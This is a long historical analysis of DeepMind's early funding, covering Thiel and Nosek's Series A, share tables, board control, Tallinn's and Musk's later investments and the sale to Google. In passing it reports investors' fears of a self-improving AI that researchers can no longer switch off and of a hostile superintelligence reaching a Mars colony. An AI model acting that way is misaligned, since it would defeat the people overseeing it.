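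Thiel may also have liked the features that put other investors off. *Book review*, a Less Wrong post about Mallaby's biography, says that Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so clearly contrarian. He was well known for the view that the best investments are ones that most people wrongly think are bad. Most people certainly thought an AGI company was a bad idea in 2010, but they also think that of many companies that turn out to be worthless. Thiel's view can therefore explain why he was willing to listen, but not why he picked DeepMind.

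### How far the accounts are independent

The story appears in two books, several newspapers and many websites, but these accounts rely on few witnesses. Nearly everything about the chess conversation comes from Hassabis.

Hassabis was telling the chess story before Metz's book came out. The notes for an episode of DeepMind's *The Podcast*, published in September 2019, said it would explore how his love of chess had helped him get funding for the company. The Sunday Times interview followed in December 2020, and *Genius Makers* in 2021. Metz was also the first-named reporter on the New York Times article of December 2023, so the book and the article largely count as one source. Business Insider based its version, written a day or so later, on the New York Times article and added only the quotations from 2017.

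Metz conducted hundreds of interviews for *Genius Makers*, according to Penguin Random House's page for the book. The same publisher's page for *The Infinity Machine* says that Hassabis talked to Mallaby for more than thirty hours, and that Mallaby also drew on Suleyman, who had fallen out with Hassabis. Mallaby's account is therefore more than a copy of Metz's, but the two are not fully independent because both writers relied on Hassabis's memory of the evening.

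A third book, *The Optimist* (2025), is a biography of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Hagey interviewed Thiel, who told her, according to Kirkus Reviews, that people should treat Altman "as more of a messiah figure". Of these books, hers therefore has the best access to the investor's side of the pitch.

| Step | In Hassabis's own words | In other accounts |
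|---|---|---|
| Long preparation | "Months" in 2020, "a year" in 2023 | None independent of him |
| Party at Thiel's house | Yes, in 2020 | Metz and colleagues |
| Introduction by Yudkowsky | Not in the 2020 quotations | Metz's book, Metz and colleagues, Mallaby as reported by Millicosm |
| Bishop and knight | Yes, in 2020 | Metz's book; Business Insider, from the New York Times |
| Pitch the next day | A meeting "secured", no day given | Metz's book; Business Insider, from the New York Times |
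| Contents of the pitch | Only the general plan, in 2026 | Metz's book |
| Thiel's doubts about London | Yes, in 2017 | Metz's book |

The claim that Yudkowsky made the introduction is better supported than the table might suggest. Hassabis had no obvious reason to invent it, since it gives him less of the credit, and two reporters who spoke to many other people accepted it. The exact words about chess are less certain, because Hassabis first gave them in print ten years after the party, when he had probably told the story many times.

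Retelling has blurred some of the details. CNBC says Hassabis was ranked second in the world at chess for his age by 12, while Metz and colleagues say he was second in the under-14 category. Business Insider calls him a chess master with several world championships. He won his world titles at the Mind Sports Olympiad, where competitors play many different games, and not in chess.

### Was Suleyman there?

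Business Insider says that Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman the following day, which would mean that all three founders made the pitch. But Business Insider was summarising a New York Times article by Metz and colleagues, which says only that Hassabis's "group" made it.

There is some reason to doubt that Suleyman was present. He did not speak at the Summit, and Millicosm, following Mallaby, describes only Hassabis and Legg as going to America to look for money. Someone might naturally have said "the founders" when only two of the three were present, and a later writer might then have filled in all three names.

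However, Suleyman could have travelled with his partners without being on the programme. He was going to run the business side of the company, so he would have been useful in a meeting with an investor, and a short book review could easily leave him out. It remains unclear whether he was at the pitch. Legg's presence is much more certain, because he was in the city that weekend and every account that names the people at the pitch includes him.

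### How much credit Yudkowsky deserves

Yudkowsky's role attracted little attention until February 2023, when Altman brought it up on Twitter. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, and that he had "helped deepmind get funded" when AGI was far outside respectable opinion. He added that Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. By then Yudkowsky was warning that AGI would probably kill everyone, so he was unlikely to welcome the praise.

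Later accounts have simplified the remark. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, describes Yudkowsky as someone "who Sam Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize", leaving out the "might" and the teasing. WIRED went further in 2025, headlining an extract from Hagey's book with the claim that Thiel's relationship with Yudkowsky had launched the AI revolution.

Altman did not witness the introduction. In 2010 he was running his own start-up and had no part in DeepMind. He knew Thiel well and may have heard about the introduction from him, but his tweet is mainly evidence of what people in Silicon Valley believed thirteen years later.

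Yudkowsky's help mattered because Thiel already knew him and funded his work. At a party full of people who wanted money, an introduction from Yudkowsky would have made two strangers seem more worth talking to. Thiel may also have taken it as a sign that Hassabis and Legg knew what they were talking about, although none of the accounts records whether Yudkowsky said anything about them beyond their names.

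Yudkowsky's introduction was probably not indispensable. Hassabis and Legg were already in the house, and Hassabis had spent months planning what to say, so he would surely have tried to speak to Thiel without an introduction. The chess remark then won Hassabis the second meeting, where the pitch still had to persuade Thiel to invest. Yudkowsky improved the odds at the one step the founders were best prepared to manage on their own.

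A stronger case for giving Yudkowsky credit, or blame, is that he had helped make AGI a serious subject for Thiel in the years before the party. Without that, Hassabis might still have got his minute with Thiel and the meeting, but then met the same confusion as in London. Altman's tweet makes most sense as a comment on this longer influence, since it mentions DeepMind's funding alongside Yudkowsky's success in interesting other people in AGI.

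Yudkowsky does not seem proud of the result. Some of his readers loosely remember him admitting that the main effect of his work was to interest people in AI and help bring DeepMind and OpenAI into existence, which by his own standards made matters worse. On Twitter in 2021, he put most of the blame elsewhere. He accused Elon Musk of wrecking humanity's chances by launching OpenAI, which he said had destroyed an early spirit of cooperation in the field. That spirit, if it existed, belonged to the years when DeepMind was the only well-funded company trying to build AGI, so he evidently thought the situation was still tolerable after Thiel's investment.

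## The first investment and its terms

Thiel was interested after the pitch, but it was his partner Luke Nosek who pushed Founders Fund to invest. Mallaby described Nosek's role to the podcaster Tim Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. Mallaby had interviewed both Thiel and Hassabis, so this account does not rely on Hassabis alone. But the conversation was friendly, and Ferriss, who had once invested in Founders Fund, said that Nosek deserved a lot more credit than he gets.

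### Nosek's search for another Musk

Nosek became one of the first partners at Founders Fund in about 2005. Early on he backed SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Mallaby thinks he persuaded the firm to raise a new fund to invest more in it. By 2010 he was looking for another founder like Musk. He had made a few other investments in frontier technology before Hassabis arrived from London.

The two men were alike in how single-minded they were. Thiel told Mallaby that "individuals tend to have one company inside them" and that for Hassabis it was a company to build AGI. Mallaby adds that Hassabis would happily have done the work at a university if he could. Investors often look for single-minded founders because they don't give up when the work gets hard. But a founder who wants AGI more than a business is also unlikely to switch to something more saleable when his investors get nervous,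 as Founders Fund later found.

Mallaby describes Thiel as keeping his distance from the company and Nosek as fully committed to it. Thiel and the other partners considered London remote, and Nosek answered that he would fly there for the board meetings.

This promise can't have meant much to Thiel, who generally doubted that sitting on boards was a good use of a partner's time and thought start-ups should succeed or fail on their own. It probably did more to reassure the other partners, who would otherwise have had nobody watching the company.

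### Deciding without a vote

Partners in most venture capital firms vote on each investment, and a few doubters can block it. Thiel instead let each partner back a company on personal conviction, and Ferriss read out a passage from Mallaby's book that explains why. Thiel thought voting would fill the fund with middle-of-the-road companies that nobody objected to. Nearly all the profit in venture capital comes from a few improbable successes, so a fund like that would do badly.

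Suppose a firm is choosing between two companies. The first has a 70% chance of doubling the investors' money and otherwise fails. The second has a 1 in 30 chance of returning the money 80 times over and otherwise fails. The first returns an average of $1.40 per dollar invested, and the second about $2.67. In a vote, most partners would choose the first company, because the second will almost certainly fail. A fund that makes dozens of such investments should still prefer the second, since it can't lose more than it invests and needs only one or two of them to succeed.

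DeepMind was an extreme case of the second kind. British venture capitalists had not understood the plan, and AI in 2010 could not reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. A firm that needed its partners to agree would probably have turned DeepMind down. At Founders Fund, Hassabis needed to convince only one partner completely, and he did.

The method's weakness is that nobody can measure the 1 in 30 in advance. A partner who greatly admires a founder will tend to guess too high, and strong conviction can win funding for a hopeless company as easily as for a good one. Ferriss asked how the firm tested its partners' convictions, and Mallaby described a lot of arguing but no formal check. A fair judgement of the method would need to count the companies that partners loved and that failed, as well as successes like SpaceX and DeepMind.

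Nosek could not act entirely on his own either. Metz reports that Thiel's partners joined the talks with DeepMind and that Nosek had to argue with them about London. In practice, the rule seems to have let one determined partner make a small investment despite his colleagues' doubts.

### What the company register confirms

When Hassabis and Legg pitched to Thiel in August 2010, DeepMind was not yet a company he could buy shares in. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, an entry in the British government's register of companies, is the official record of its formation. Its first director was Tom Pickthorn, a Cambridge solicitor. Its original name, Friars 2022 Limited, suggests that it was one of a numbered series of empty companies that lawyers keep ready for clients.

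| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 September 2010 | Pickthorn becomes first director of Friars 2022 Limited |
| 15 November 2010 | The company changes its name to DeepMind Technologies |
| 7 December 2010 | Hassabis replaces Pickthorn; Suleyman becomes company secretary |
| 22 December 2010 | The company issues shares |
| 23 February 2011 | Nosek and David Gammon join the board |
| 25 February 2011 | The company issues more shares |
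| 23 December 2011 | Gammon leaves; Legg, Suleyman and Tallinn join the board |
| 28 December 2011 to 12 March 2012 | The company issues shares several times |

The share issue that Companies House dates to 25 February 2011 is almost certainly the Series A, since Nosek had joined the board two days earlier. That puts the investment just over six months after the pitch, so CNBC's account that Thiel invested within a few months is about right.

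The register's list of filings does not give the buyers' names or the price they paid. MrWeb, a market research news site, reported in 2014 that Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had founded DeepMind in 2011, but the list shows that the company had Companies House paperwork in that name by November 2010. It probably had very little money until the following February.

### David Gammon

Hassabis had found one interested financier in Britain, David Gammon. Mallaby's book describes him as eccentric and as the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor. Gammon told Mallaby that there was "a deeply religious aspect to AGI" and that building it meant finding God's algorithm. Like Thiel, who had a taste for contrarian bets, Gammon was attracted by something other than DeepMind's business prospects.

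It is unclear whether Gammon invested before Founders Fund did. Mallaby's phrase implies that Gammon had not yet committed when Hassabis met Thiel. The share issue of 22 December 2010 could have been an early investment by Gammon or someone else, but the founders also had to divide ownership of their newly acquired company among themselves, probably at about that time.

Hassabis later called Thiel his first "major" investor, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, a reprint of a Business Insider report. That wording allows for an earlier, smaller investor. But Gammon joined the board on the same day as Nosek, so if he invested at all, he most likely did so in the same round. Tallinn did not take part in that round, the Series A, according to his comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

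### About half the company for about $2 million

Mallaby told Ferriss that Founders Fund invested $2 million at a $4 million valuation, which gave it half the company. Metz and colleagues put the investment at $2.25 million. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese commentator's notes on Mallaby's biography, puts it at $2.3 million for nearly half the shares.

These may all be the same payment. DeepMind was a British company, and $2.25 million was almost exactly £1.4 million at the early 2011 exchange rate of about $1.61 to the pound. If the two sides agreed on a round sum in pounds, writers could have converted and rounded it differently.

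The size of the stake is harder to determine, partly because it is unclear whether the $4 million valuation includes the investment. If it does, $2 million bought 50% of the company. If it doesn't, DeepMind was worth $6 million after the investment, and $2 million bought 33%. The stake also depends on which of the reported sums is right.

| Sum invested | Stake if $4 million is the value after the investment | Stake if $4 million is the value before it |
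|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 50% | 33% |
| $2.25 million | 56% | 36% |
| $2.3 million | 57.5% | 36.5% |

Mallaby says Founders Fund got half, so his $4 million valuation must be the value after the investment. But at that valuation, the larger sums would have bought a clear majority. If the firm paid $2.3 million for slightly less than half, DeepMind was worth nearly $5 million after the round. The $4 million is probably rounded too.

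The shareholdings at the time of the sale to Google provide a rough check. Business Insider took them from DeepMind's annual return, and Pulse gives the following numbers:

| Shareholder | Shares | Percentage of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Everyone else | 6,876,188 | 41.9% |

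The article opens with the claim that Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, owned more shares than all three founders. It owned more than each founder individually, but together the founders had 5,039,683 shares, about half a million more than the firm.

That is a little surprising if Founders Fund began with half. Founders seldom buy shares in later rounds, so an investor who starts with as many shares as the founders should end up with at least as many. If the three founders neither sold nor received shares after the Series A, and Founders Fund sold none, then in February 2011 the founders already had their 5.04 million shares and Founders Fund had at most 4.49 million. Its stake was therefore at most 4.49 ÷ 9.53, or 47%, even if nobody else owned shares.

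This is consistent with Huxiu's "nearly half", but it is only an upper limit. The true stake was lower if Gammon or early employees also had shares, or if Founders Fund acquired some of its holding later, so a third is still possible. The limit would be too low if DeepMind later gave its founders extra shares to make up for dilution, as companies sometimes do. On balance, "a little under half" is the best description.

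Even so, it was a very large stake, since first-round investors more often take about a fifth. Hassabis and his partners had no product and hardly any other offers, so they had little bargaining power.

### Who controlled the board

A spokesperson for DeepMind told Business Insider that Nosek represented Founders Fund on the board and that "the founders always held a board majority." A simple count of the directors listed at Companies House does not support this. From February to December 2011 there were three directors, Hassabis, Nosek and Gammon, and only Hassabis was a founder. Suleyman was company secretary, an administrative post without a vote.

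The founders held three of the five board seats once Legg and Suleyman joined in December 2011. Bart Swanson, an American executive, became the sixth director in June 2013, which left the founders with half the seats.

The spokesperson's claim could still be true, because a British company's rules can give some directors more than one vote. If each director had one vote, Gammon would have decided any dispute between Hassabis and Nosek for most of 2011. There is no sign of such a dispute. Nosek was Hassabis's strongest supporter, and the firm's later doubts came from partners who did not sit on the board.

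### The partners' doubts

Nosek went to London for the meetings as he had promised and, by Mallaby's account, came back excited every time. His partners in San Francisco, who did not have these conversations with Hassabis, remained sceptical. Nosek may have been more confident because he knew more about the work, or just because he had spent more time with Hassabis, who was very persuasive.

The disagreement hardly mattered while only $2 million was at stake. It grew during the Series B and Series C rounds, when DeepMind needed more money and the partners started to ask whether there would be a product. The question frustrated Hassabis. He told Mallaby that AGI would transform every product or make it obsolete, so anyone who asked what DeepMind was going to sell did not understand AGI.

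Hassabis had some right to be annoyed, since he had never promised a product and Founders Fund had bought its stake on that basis. But any company that said it was building AGI could have given the same answer, even if it was making no progress, and the partners needed some way to tell whether DeepMind was such a company. DeepMind could also describe itself in more ordinary terms. In its report on the sale, MrWeb wrote that the company built learning algorithms for e-commerce and games.

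Nosek repeatedly assured Hassabis that Founders Fund would lead the next round. The lead investor negotiates the price and usually invests the most, and other investors then join on the same terms. At the last minute, Founders Fund refused to lead the Series C, although it did invest some money. This was worse for Hassabis than an early refusal because he had less time to find another lead investor, and any new investor would wonder why the firm that knew DeepMind best had stepped back.

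According to Millicosm's summary of Mallaby's book, Thiel decided in late 2012 that DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Millicosm finds the second reason bizarre for that date, since most people still had no interest in AI. That reason makes more sense from Thiel's point of view. After that year's image-recognition result, large companies were beginning to compete for people who built neural networks, and an investor who looks for neglected companies loses his advantage when others start bidding.

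Millicosm also writes that Thiel abandoned further investment, which doesn't quite match Mallaby's statement that Founders Fund took part in the Series C. The review may have simplified, or Thiel may have lost interest while his firm still made a smaller contribution. Mallaby's statement is the better source on what the firm did.

### From the Series C to the sale

DeepMind raised $25 million in its Series C in 2013, according to Huxiu, with $13.6 million of it from an investor in Hong Kong. That was twice what it had raised in the first two rounds together, but the cost of competing in AI was rising faster. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a leading researcher on neural networks, had auctioned a company consisting of himself and two students. DeepMind, which had raised only $12 million by then, bid $10 million, and Google won with $44 million.

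Hassabis was tired of having to prove DeepMind's worth in every funding round. Millicosm writes that he was not enthusiastic about joining Google but disliked fundraising more. Google could also supply the computing power and research budget he wanted. A dependable lead investor would have spared him some of the fundraising, so Founders Fund's retreat probably made a sale more likely. But the firm probably could not have prevented one, because no venture fund of its kind could match Google's computing power.

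The sale went through on 24 January 2014. All six directors, including Hassabis and Nosek, resigned that day, and Google's appointees replaced them. Google confirmed the purchase without giving a price. MrWeb reported $400 million to $500 million at the time, Business Insider later gave $600 million, and Mallaby gives $650 million. Mallaby's figure is probably the best, because he spent many hours with the man who negotiated the sale.

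Founders Fund owned 27.4% of the shares. The total of 16.4 million shares behind this percentage looks sound. Companies House recorded share capital of £1,550.62 on 2 December 2013, which comes to 15.5 million shares if each had a nominal value of a hundredth of a penny, and DeepMind could easily have issued the rest before the sale. If every share earned the same amount, Founders Fund received roughly the following:

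| Reported price of DeepMind | Founders Fund's part |
|---|---|
| $400 million | $109 million |
| $500 million | $137 million |
| $600 million | $164 million |
| $650 million | $178 million |

Mallaby disagrees with some people in Britain who complained that DeepMind was sold too cheaply, because Google spent almost $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the next ten years, much of it in London. That is a good argument from the point of view of Hassabis or the British technology industry, but not from that of Founders Fund, which gave up its claim on anything DeepMind achieved after January 2014.

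Founders Fund still made at least seven times its money, and probably a good deal more, in just under three years. At the $650 million price, its shares were worth $178 million, which is 89 times the original $2 million, but the true multiple is lower because the firm also paid for shares in the Series C. The total it invested is unknown, though it can't have been more than about $23 million, which is all the money DeepMind is reported to have raised minus the $13.6 million from Hong Kong.

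## How Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk came to invest later

Jaan Tallinn took no part in DeepMind's Series A, but his investment fund bought shares in the Series B and Series C and ended up with about 1% of the company. Writers often list him among DeepMind's first backers, and some pair him with Thiel as if the two had launched the company together. Tallinn called one such claim "moderately misleading" in 2025.

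When Google bought DeepMind, that 1% was worth between $4 million and $6.5 million, depending on which reported price is right. Pulse lists two other small holdings from the annual return, Elon Musk's and Geoffrey Hinton's. Hinton is a neural network researcher, and DeepMind had tried to buy his company.

| Shareholder | Shares | Percentage of the company | Value at $400 million | Value at $650 million |
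|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | $12.3 million | $20.0 million |
| Tallinn's fund | about 164,000 | about 1% | $4.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Hinton | 13,126 | 0.08% | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |

These values assume that every share earned the same amount. Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a newsletter article based on Mallaby's biography, offers some support for this. It puts Hassabis's proceeds at $136 million, which is what his 20.9% would have been worth at $650 million, although Mallaby may have got the figure from the same calculation.

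Some early reports wrongly called Tallinn a founder. Ciencia en Canoa's *Google Acquires Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind For $400M* (2014), a blog's copy of a news story from the day Google confirmed the purchase, lists Hassabis, Legg and Tallinn as the founders and omits Suleyman. MrWeb correctly called Tallinn an investor at about the same time. The mistake may have come from the company register, which shows that Tallinn, Legg and Suleyman became directors on the same day.

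### Tallinn's route to the board

Tallinn sold his Skype shares in 2005, when eBay bought the company. He came to AI through Overcoming Bias, a blog where Yudkowsky was then writing. The idea that persuaded him was recursive self-improvement, which he traces to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. An AI that is good at designing AI can improve its own design. The improved version is even better at designing AI and can improve itself again, so the system might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone could react.

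In a public conversation in San Francisco in 2018, Tallinn said he still thought one way things could go badly wrong was an accident in a laboratory building a system that learns how to learn. The system starts to improve its own learning, and the researchers find that they can no longer turn it off. By then he also took slower dangers seriously, such as a world in which people are no longer the best planners, and he rather missed having "just one fairly crisp idea" to worry about.

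Tallinn judged these arguments the way a programmer checks code. He looked for a bug, and if he couldn't find one, he gave the argument some probability of being right. He said this helped him assess the claims of "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute", whom he got to know in person. By December 2010 he trusted them enough to match other people's donations.

Tallinn had also noticed that people who dismissed a warning from Yudkowsky might listen to the same warning from an engineer who had helped build Skype. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, had heard the arguments about AI many times but began to take them seriously only when he met Tallinn, a practical software developer who believed them. The two men helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012.

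Tallinn spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2011 and in San Francisco in October 2012. MIRI's list of speakers does not include him for 2010, the year Hassabis and Legg spoke. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tallinn on stage in 2018, recalled that they had met eight years earlier and that Tallinn had spoken at a Summit, which suggests a 2010 talk. Labenz was probably off by a year, or he met Tallinn in 2010 and heard him speak later.

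Tallinn joined DeepMind's board on 23 December 2011, about two months after the New York talk. Nobody seems to have recorded who introduced him to Hassabis. Yudkowsky knew both men, Legg knew Yudkowsky, and Nosek was on DeepMind's board while his partner Thiel was funding the Institute, so any of them could have done it. DeepMind, a London start-up, might also have found Tallinn without the Institute's help, since he was a European technology investor with his own money.

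Companies House gives his address as Ambient Sound Investments in Tallinn, Estonia, and his occupation as investor. He is a partner in that firm, so it is the most likely candidate for the fund that bought the shares. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a speaker's profile from a Singapore government conference on AI, describes him as a former "investor director" of DeepMind. An investor director joins a company's board because investors have put money in, usually under a term in the investment agreement, but British law still requires them to act in the interests of the whole company.

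The shares DeepMind issued over the next three months were almost certainly the Series B. Gammon left the board the day Tallinn joined, so Tallinn in effect took over the only seat that did not belong to a founder or Founders Fund.

One of five board seats was a lot for Tallinn, who would end up with 1% of the company. Musk later held three times as many shares and never became a director. Tallinn's percentage may have been higher before the Series C diluted it, and he may have represented several small investors. But the founders probably wanted him for more than his money, since he had helped build a company with hundreds of millions of users and already believed that AGI was possible.

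### Investing in something dangerous

By the time Tallinn joined the board, he had invested in an AI laboratory and thought that an accident in one could be catastrophic. The prospect of profit does not explain his investment well. In 2018 he said, half-jokingly, that the human economy quite likely would not survive the arrival of human-level AI. If so, there was no point in maximising a fortune that would become meaningless, and he planned to give his money away faster.

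An investor worried about AI could hope to influence the company. As a director, Tallinn could see the research early, question the founders and vote. He could also hope to take the place of a less concerned investor. If a company already has all the investors it needs, replacing one with another does not make it grow faster.

Investing in an AI company to restrain its work can instead speed that work up, depending on how much other people want to invest. If a company is trying to raise $10 million and has offers of $15 million from others, a worried investor who supplies $1 million changes who owns the company but not how much it can spend. If the others offer only $6 million, the same investment increases the company's budget by a sixth.

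DeepMind wanted to raise $65 million in its Series C and got just over $25 million, so Tallinn's money in that round almost certainly paid for research that would otherwise have gone unfunded. But two large investors together supplied $22.8 million, which left only two or three million dollars for Tallinn's fund and everyone else. His effect on the pace of AI research through DeepMind must have been small, as must any influence that depended on the size of his stake.

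Tallinn's influence as a board member is harder to assess. A director with one vote can't stop a research programme that the founders want, but he may be able to change how they think about it. Legg had been warning publicly about superintelligence since before the company existed, so at least one founder was already concerned about the risk.

Tallinn became doubtful about mixing safety and profit. In 2018 he said that he supported almost entirely non-profits, citing a rule from computer science that a system with two goals does worse on each than a system with only one. By that rule, an organisation that tries both to help the world and to make money has to trade some of one for the other.

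He also doubted the usual pitch of AGI companies, which was to do basic research and then use the results to get ahead commercially. He compared it to a start-up planning to profit from its own discoveries in fundamental physics, which he thought investors would find silly. He thought the most capable AI groups were in universities or in well-separated parts of big companies with plenty of cash. DeepMind had started with the pitch he was criticising, but by 2018 it was a well-separated part of Google.

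Despite these doubts, in 2021 he led the first large funding round, of $124 million, for Anthropic, an AI company whose founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought it wasn't giving safety enough attention. In April 2023 he told a journalist that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation". He thought Anthropic took safety more seriously than its competitors did, but still wasn't sure that it or anyone else should be doing such dangerous work. By then he had come to think that his AI investments had failed to achieve what he wanted.

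Tallinn also called publicly for limits on companies like the ones he had funded. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that people could do it safely.

Anthropic's public offering left Tallinn with an estimated fortune of more than $20 billion by November 2026. He now has a better answer to the objection than he had in 2011, because he can spend the proceeds on reducing the danger. The answer works only if his donations do more good than his investments did harm, which is very hard to measure. It also doesn't help much in DeepMind's case, because his fund could have made at most a few million dollars.

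### Musk and the trip to Mars

Elon Musk reached DeepMind through Founders Fund rather than the Singularity Institute. He had been at PayPal with Thiel and Nosek, and the firm had backed SpaceX. Nosek introduced him to Hassabis at a Founders Fund conference in 2012.

Hassabis says that he and Musk "hit it off right away" and that he visited Musk at his rocket factory, according to Magzter's *The Control Key*, an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. They sat in the SpaceX canteen, overlooking the assembly lines, a few years before a 2015 meeting about AI safety there. Musk explained that he wanted to send rockets to Mars because a settlement there might preserve human consciousness if a world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation destroyed life on Earth.

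Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless AI made the trip too, in which case it could destroy the colony as well. Business Insider, summarising the New York Times, reports that this left Musk dumbfounded.

The remark was clever because Musk's plan for a second planet would protect people only from disasters that strike each planet separately. Suppose each planet's population has a 1 in 100 chance of being wiped out in a given century. If the disasters are independent, the chance of losing both populations in the same century is 1 in 10,000. An asteroid that hits Earth, for example, does no damage on Mars. But a hostile superintelligence could travel to Mars or send a copy of itself by radio, so the chance of losing both would be much closer to 1 in 100.

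Hassabis won Musk's attention as he had won Thiel's, by telling each man something new about a subject he already cared about. There is no sign, though, that he had prepared for Musk as he had for Thiel. The chess remark to Thiel had nothing to do with AI, while the Mars remark to Musk was a warning about the technology Hassabis was asking people to fund, and would have put off most investors. According to the New York Times, Musk invested soon afterwards to learn more about the technology.

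Peter Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, bought its first DeepMind shares more than a year before Musk invested. Business Insider's summary says that Musk invested "along with Peter Thiel", which could suggest that they came in together. This minor mistake hides the fact that Thiel's firm had to invest before its conference and partners could bring Hassabis and Musk together.

It isn't clear which round Musk joined or how much he paid. He may have paid $5 million for his 505,051 shares, since that sum would buy that many at $9.90 each, to the nearest share. Other sums and prices would give the same number, so this is only a reasonable guess. If it is right, he made about four times his money at the $650 million price, and he can't have bought all his shares in the Series C, because less than $5 million of that round was left after the two largest investors.

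### Musk's attempt to stop the sale

Musk's investment let him follow DeepMind's work but gave him no say in who bought it. According to a long summary of Mallaby's biography on TianPan.co (2026), Hassabis and Larry Page of Google attended Musk's birthday party at a rented castle in Napa Valley in autumn 2013. Page walked round the grounds with Hassabis and asked him why he wanted to spend most of his career building the computers and organisation that AGI would need, when Google already had them.

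Musk and Page had been arguing about what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people. According to Readly's *The control key* (2023), another copy of the Isaacson extract, Page thought this would simply be the next stage of evolution, and that a machine's consciousness would be just as valuable as a person's. Musk thought human consciousness was a precious flicker of light that people should not allow to go out. Page accused him of favouring his own species, and Musk agreed.

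The same concern had led Musk to plan a settlement on Mars, and it helps explain why he was dismayed to learn that Page was going to buy DeepMind. He told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", and he and Nosek tried to raise money for a rival offer. According to TianPan.co's summary, they never submitted a written proposal to DeepMind's board.

Nosek was in an odd position, because he sat on that board for a firm that stood to make more than $100 million from the sale. Musk held 3.1% of the shares, too few to block the sale by himself, and the two men would have had to match both Google's price and its computers.

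### The money from Hong Kong

Thiel, Nosek, Tallinn and Musk were all connected to the Institute, PayPal or both. Another DeepMind investor, Scott Banister, had been an early PayPal director. The largest investment in the Series C came from outside this network, from Horizons Ventures, the private investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing.

Solina Chau, who founded Horizons, met Hassabis in 2012. According to TianPan.co, they got on quickly, and she was more interested in the science than in when DeepMind would have a product. DeepMind first offered her $2.5 million worth of shares in the round, but she wanted more. When Founders Fund refused to lead, many more shares became available, so Suleyman went back to her and she invested $13.6 million.

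Blockworks reports that DeepMind nearly missed payroll before it found the money. Hassabis told Mallaby that coming close to running out was "deeply scary".

Summaries of Mallaby's book differ on what Founders Fund did. Blockworks says it went back on a promise to invest $10 million, while TianPan.co says it gave up the lead but still contributed $9.2 million. Both could be correct if the firm had planned to invest about $19 million. Otherwise, one summary has probably confused the money withdrawn with the money invested. If the $9.2 million figure is right, Founders Fund invested at least $11.5 million in DeepMind in total.

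The date of the crisis is also uncertain. TianPan.co puts it in late 2013, but Bart Swanson joined the board on 11 June. Kando, a database of start-up investors, lists Horizons Ventures in his career history, so he most likely took the seat on behalf of Horizons. That would mean Chau had agreed to invest by early summer, which fits better with Thiel's loss of interest in late 2012 and leaves time for the talks with Google.

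Horizons was a busy and fairly ordinary technology investor. CB Insights, a company that tracks private investment, counted 22 disclosed deals by the firm in 2013, five and a half times as many as in 2010. Its other investments included Facebook, the navigation app Waze and a maker of plant-based food. From 2009 on, it joined 57 disclosed deals worth a total of $438 million, an average of about $7.7 million each. Its contribution to DeepMind was larger than that average, and most of those deals were at an earlier stage.

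The known investors, arranged by round, are as follows:

| Round | Shares issued | Amount raised | Known investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | February 2011 | About $2.3 million, plus Gammon's money | Founders Fund, probably Gammon |
| Series B | December 2011 to March 2012 | Just under $10 million | Tallinn's fund, others |
| Series C | 2013 | Just over $25 million | Horizons ($13.6 million), Founders Fund ($9.2 million), Tallinn's fund |
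| Unknown | 2012 or 2013 | Unknown | Musk |

The total comes to about $37 million. TianPan.co says that DeepMind raised more than $50 million before the sale, but the amounts it lists for individual investors add up to far less. If the lower total is right, Horizons supplied more than a third of all the money DeepMind raised from investors.

Gammon was also outside the circle, but he was involved from the beginning. Blockworks reports that in 2010 he told Hassabis and Suleyman he would invest only if they came to his house and won the votes of his wife, an artist, and his three teenage sons. He warned Hassabis that he would have to explain AGI to the youngest. Hassabis, who saw himself as a serious scientist, did not enjoy pitching to a fourteen-year-old, but the family voted unanimously in favour. Hassabis later said that he could not have got the company started without Gammon.

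So DeepMind had at least one willing investor in Britain in its first year. He probably invested little, since Hassabis still had to sell nearly half the company to Founders Fund. DeepMind did not raise large sums from outside Thiel's circle until 2013, almost three years after the party at Thiel's house.

By then DeepMind was also much easier to believe in. It had about fifty researchers and its Atari program to show, and neural networks had become respectable. Chau could judge the company by its work, which nobody could do in 2010. She could also see that Founders Fund had invested at least twice. Suleyman used the names of such investors to promote DeepMind. He liked to tell people that Thiel, Chau and Musk were all billionaires backing the company, but later admitted this was a bluff, since none of them had promised to fund AGI for as long as it took.

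## Whether concern about AI risk travelled with the money

There is good evidence that Legg was worried about superintelligence before the Summit, and that Tallinn and Musk, both now well known for warning about AI, were worried when they invested. There is no evidence that any investor made DeepMind promise to do anything about the risk. The company's only known safety conditions date from January 2014, when the founders obtained them from Google as part of the sale.

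### Legg's warnings

Legg had already written about the danger in his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008). Most of the thesis is mathematics about Hutter's AIXI, but Legg closed by discussing the wider implications of superintelligent machines, a topic he thought deserved more study. He wrote that such a machine would come close to "something approaching absolute power", and that careful preparation might avert a disaster and bring great prosperity.

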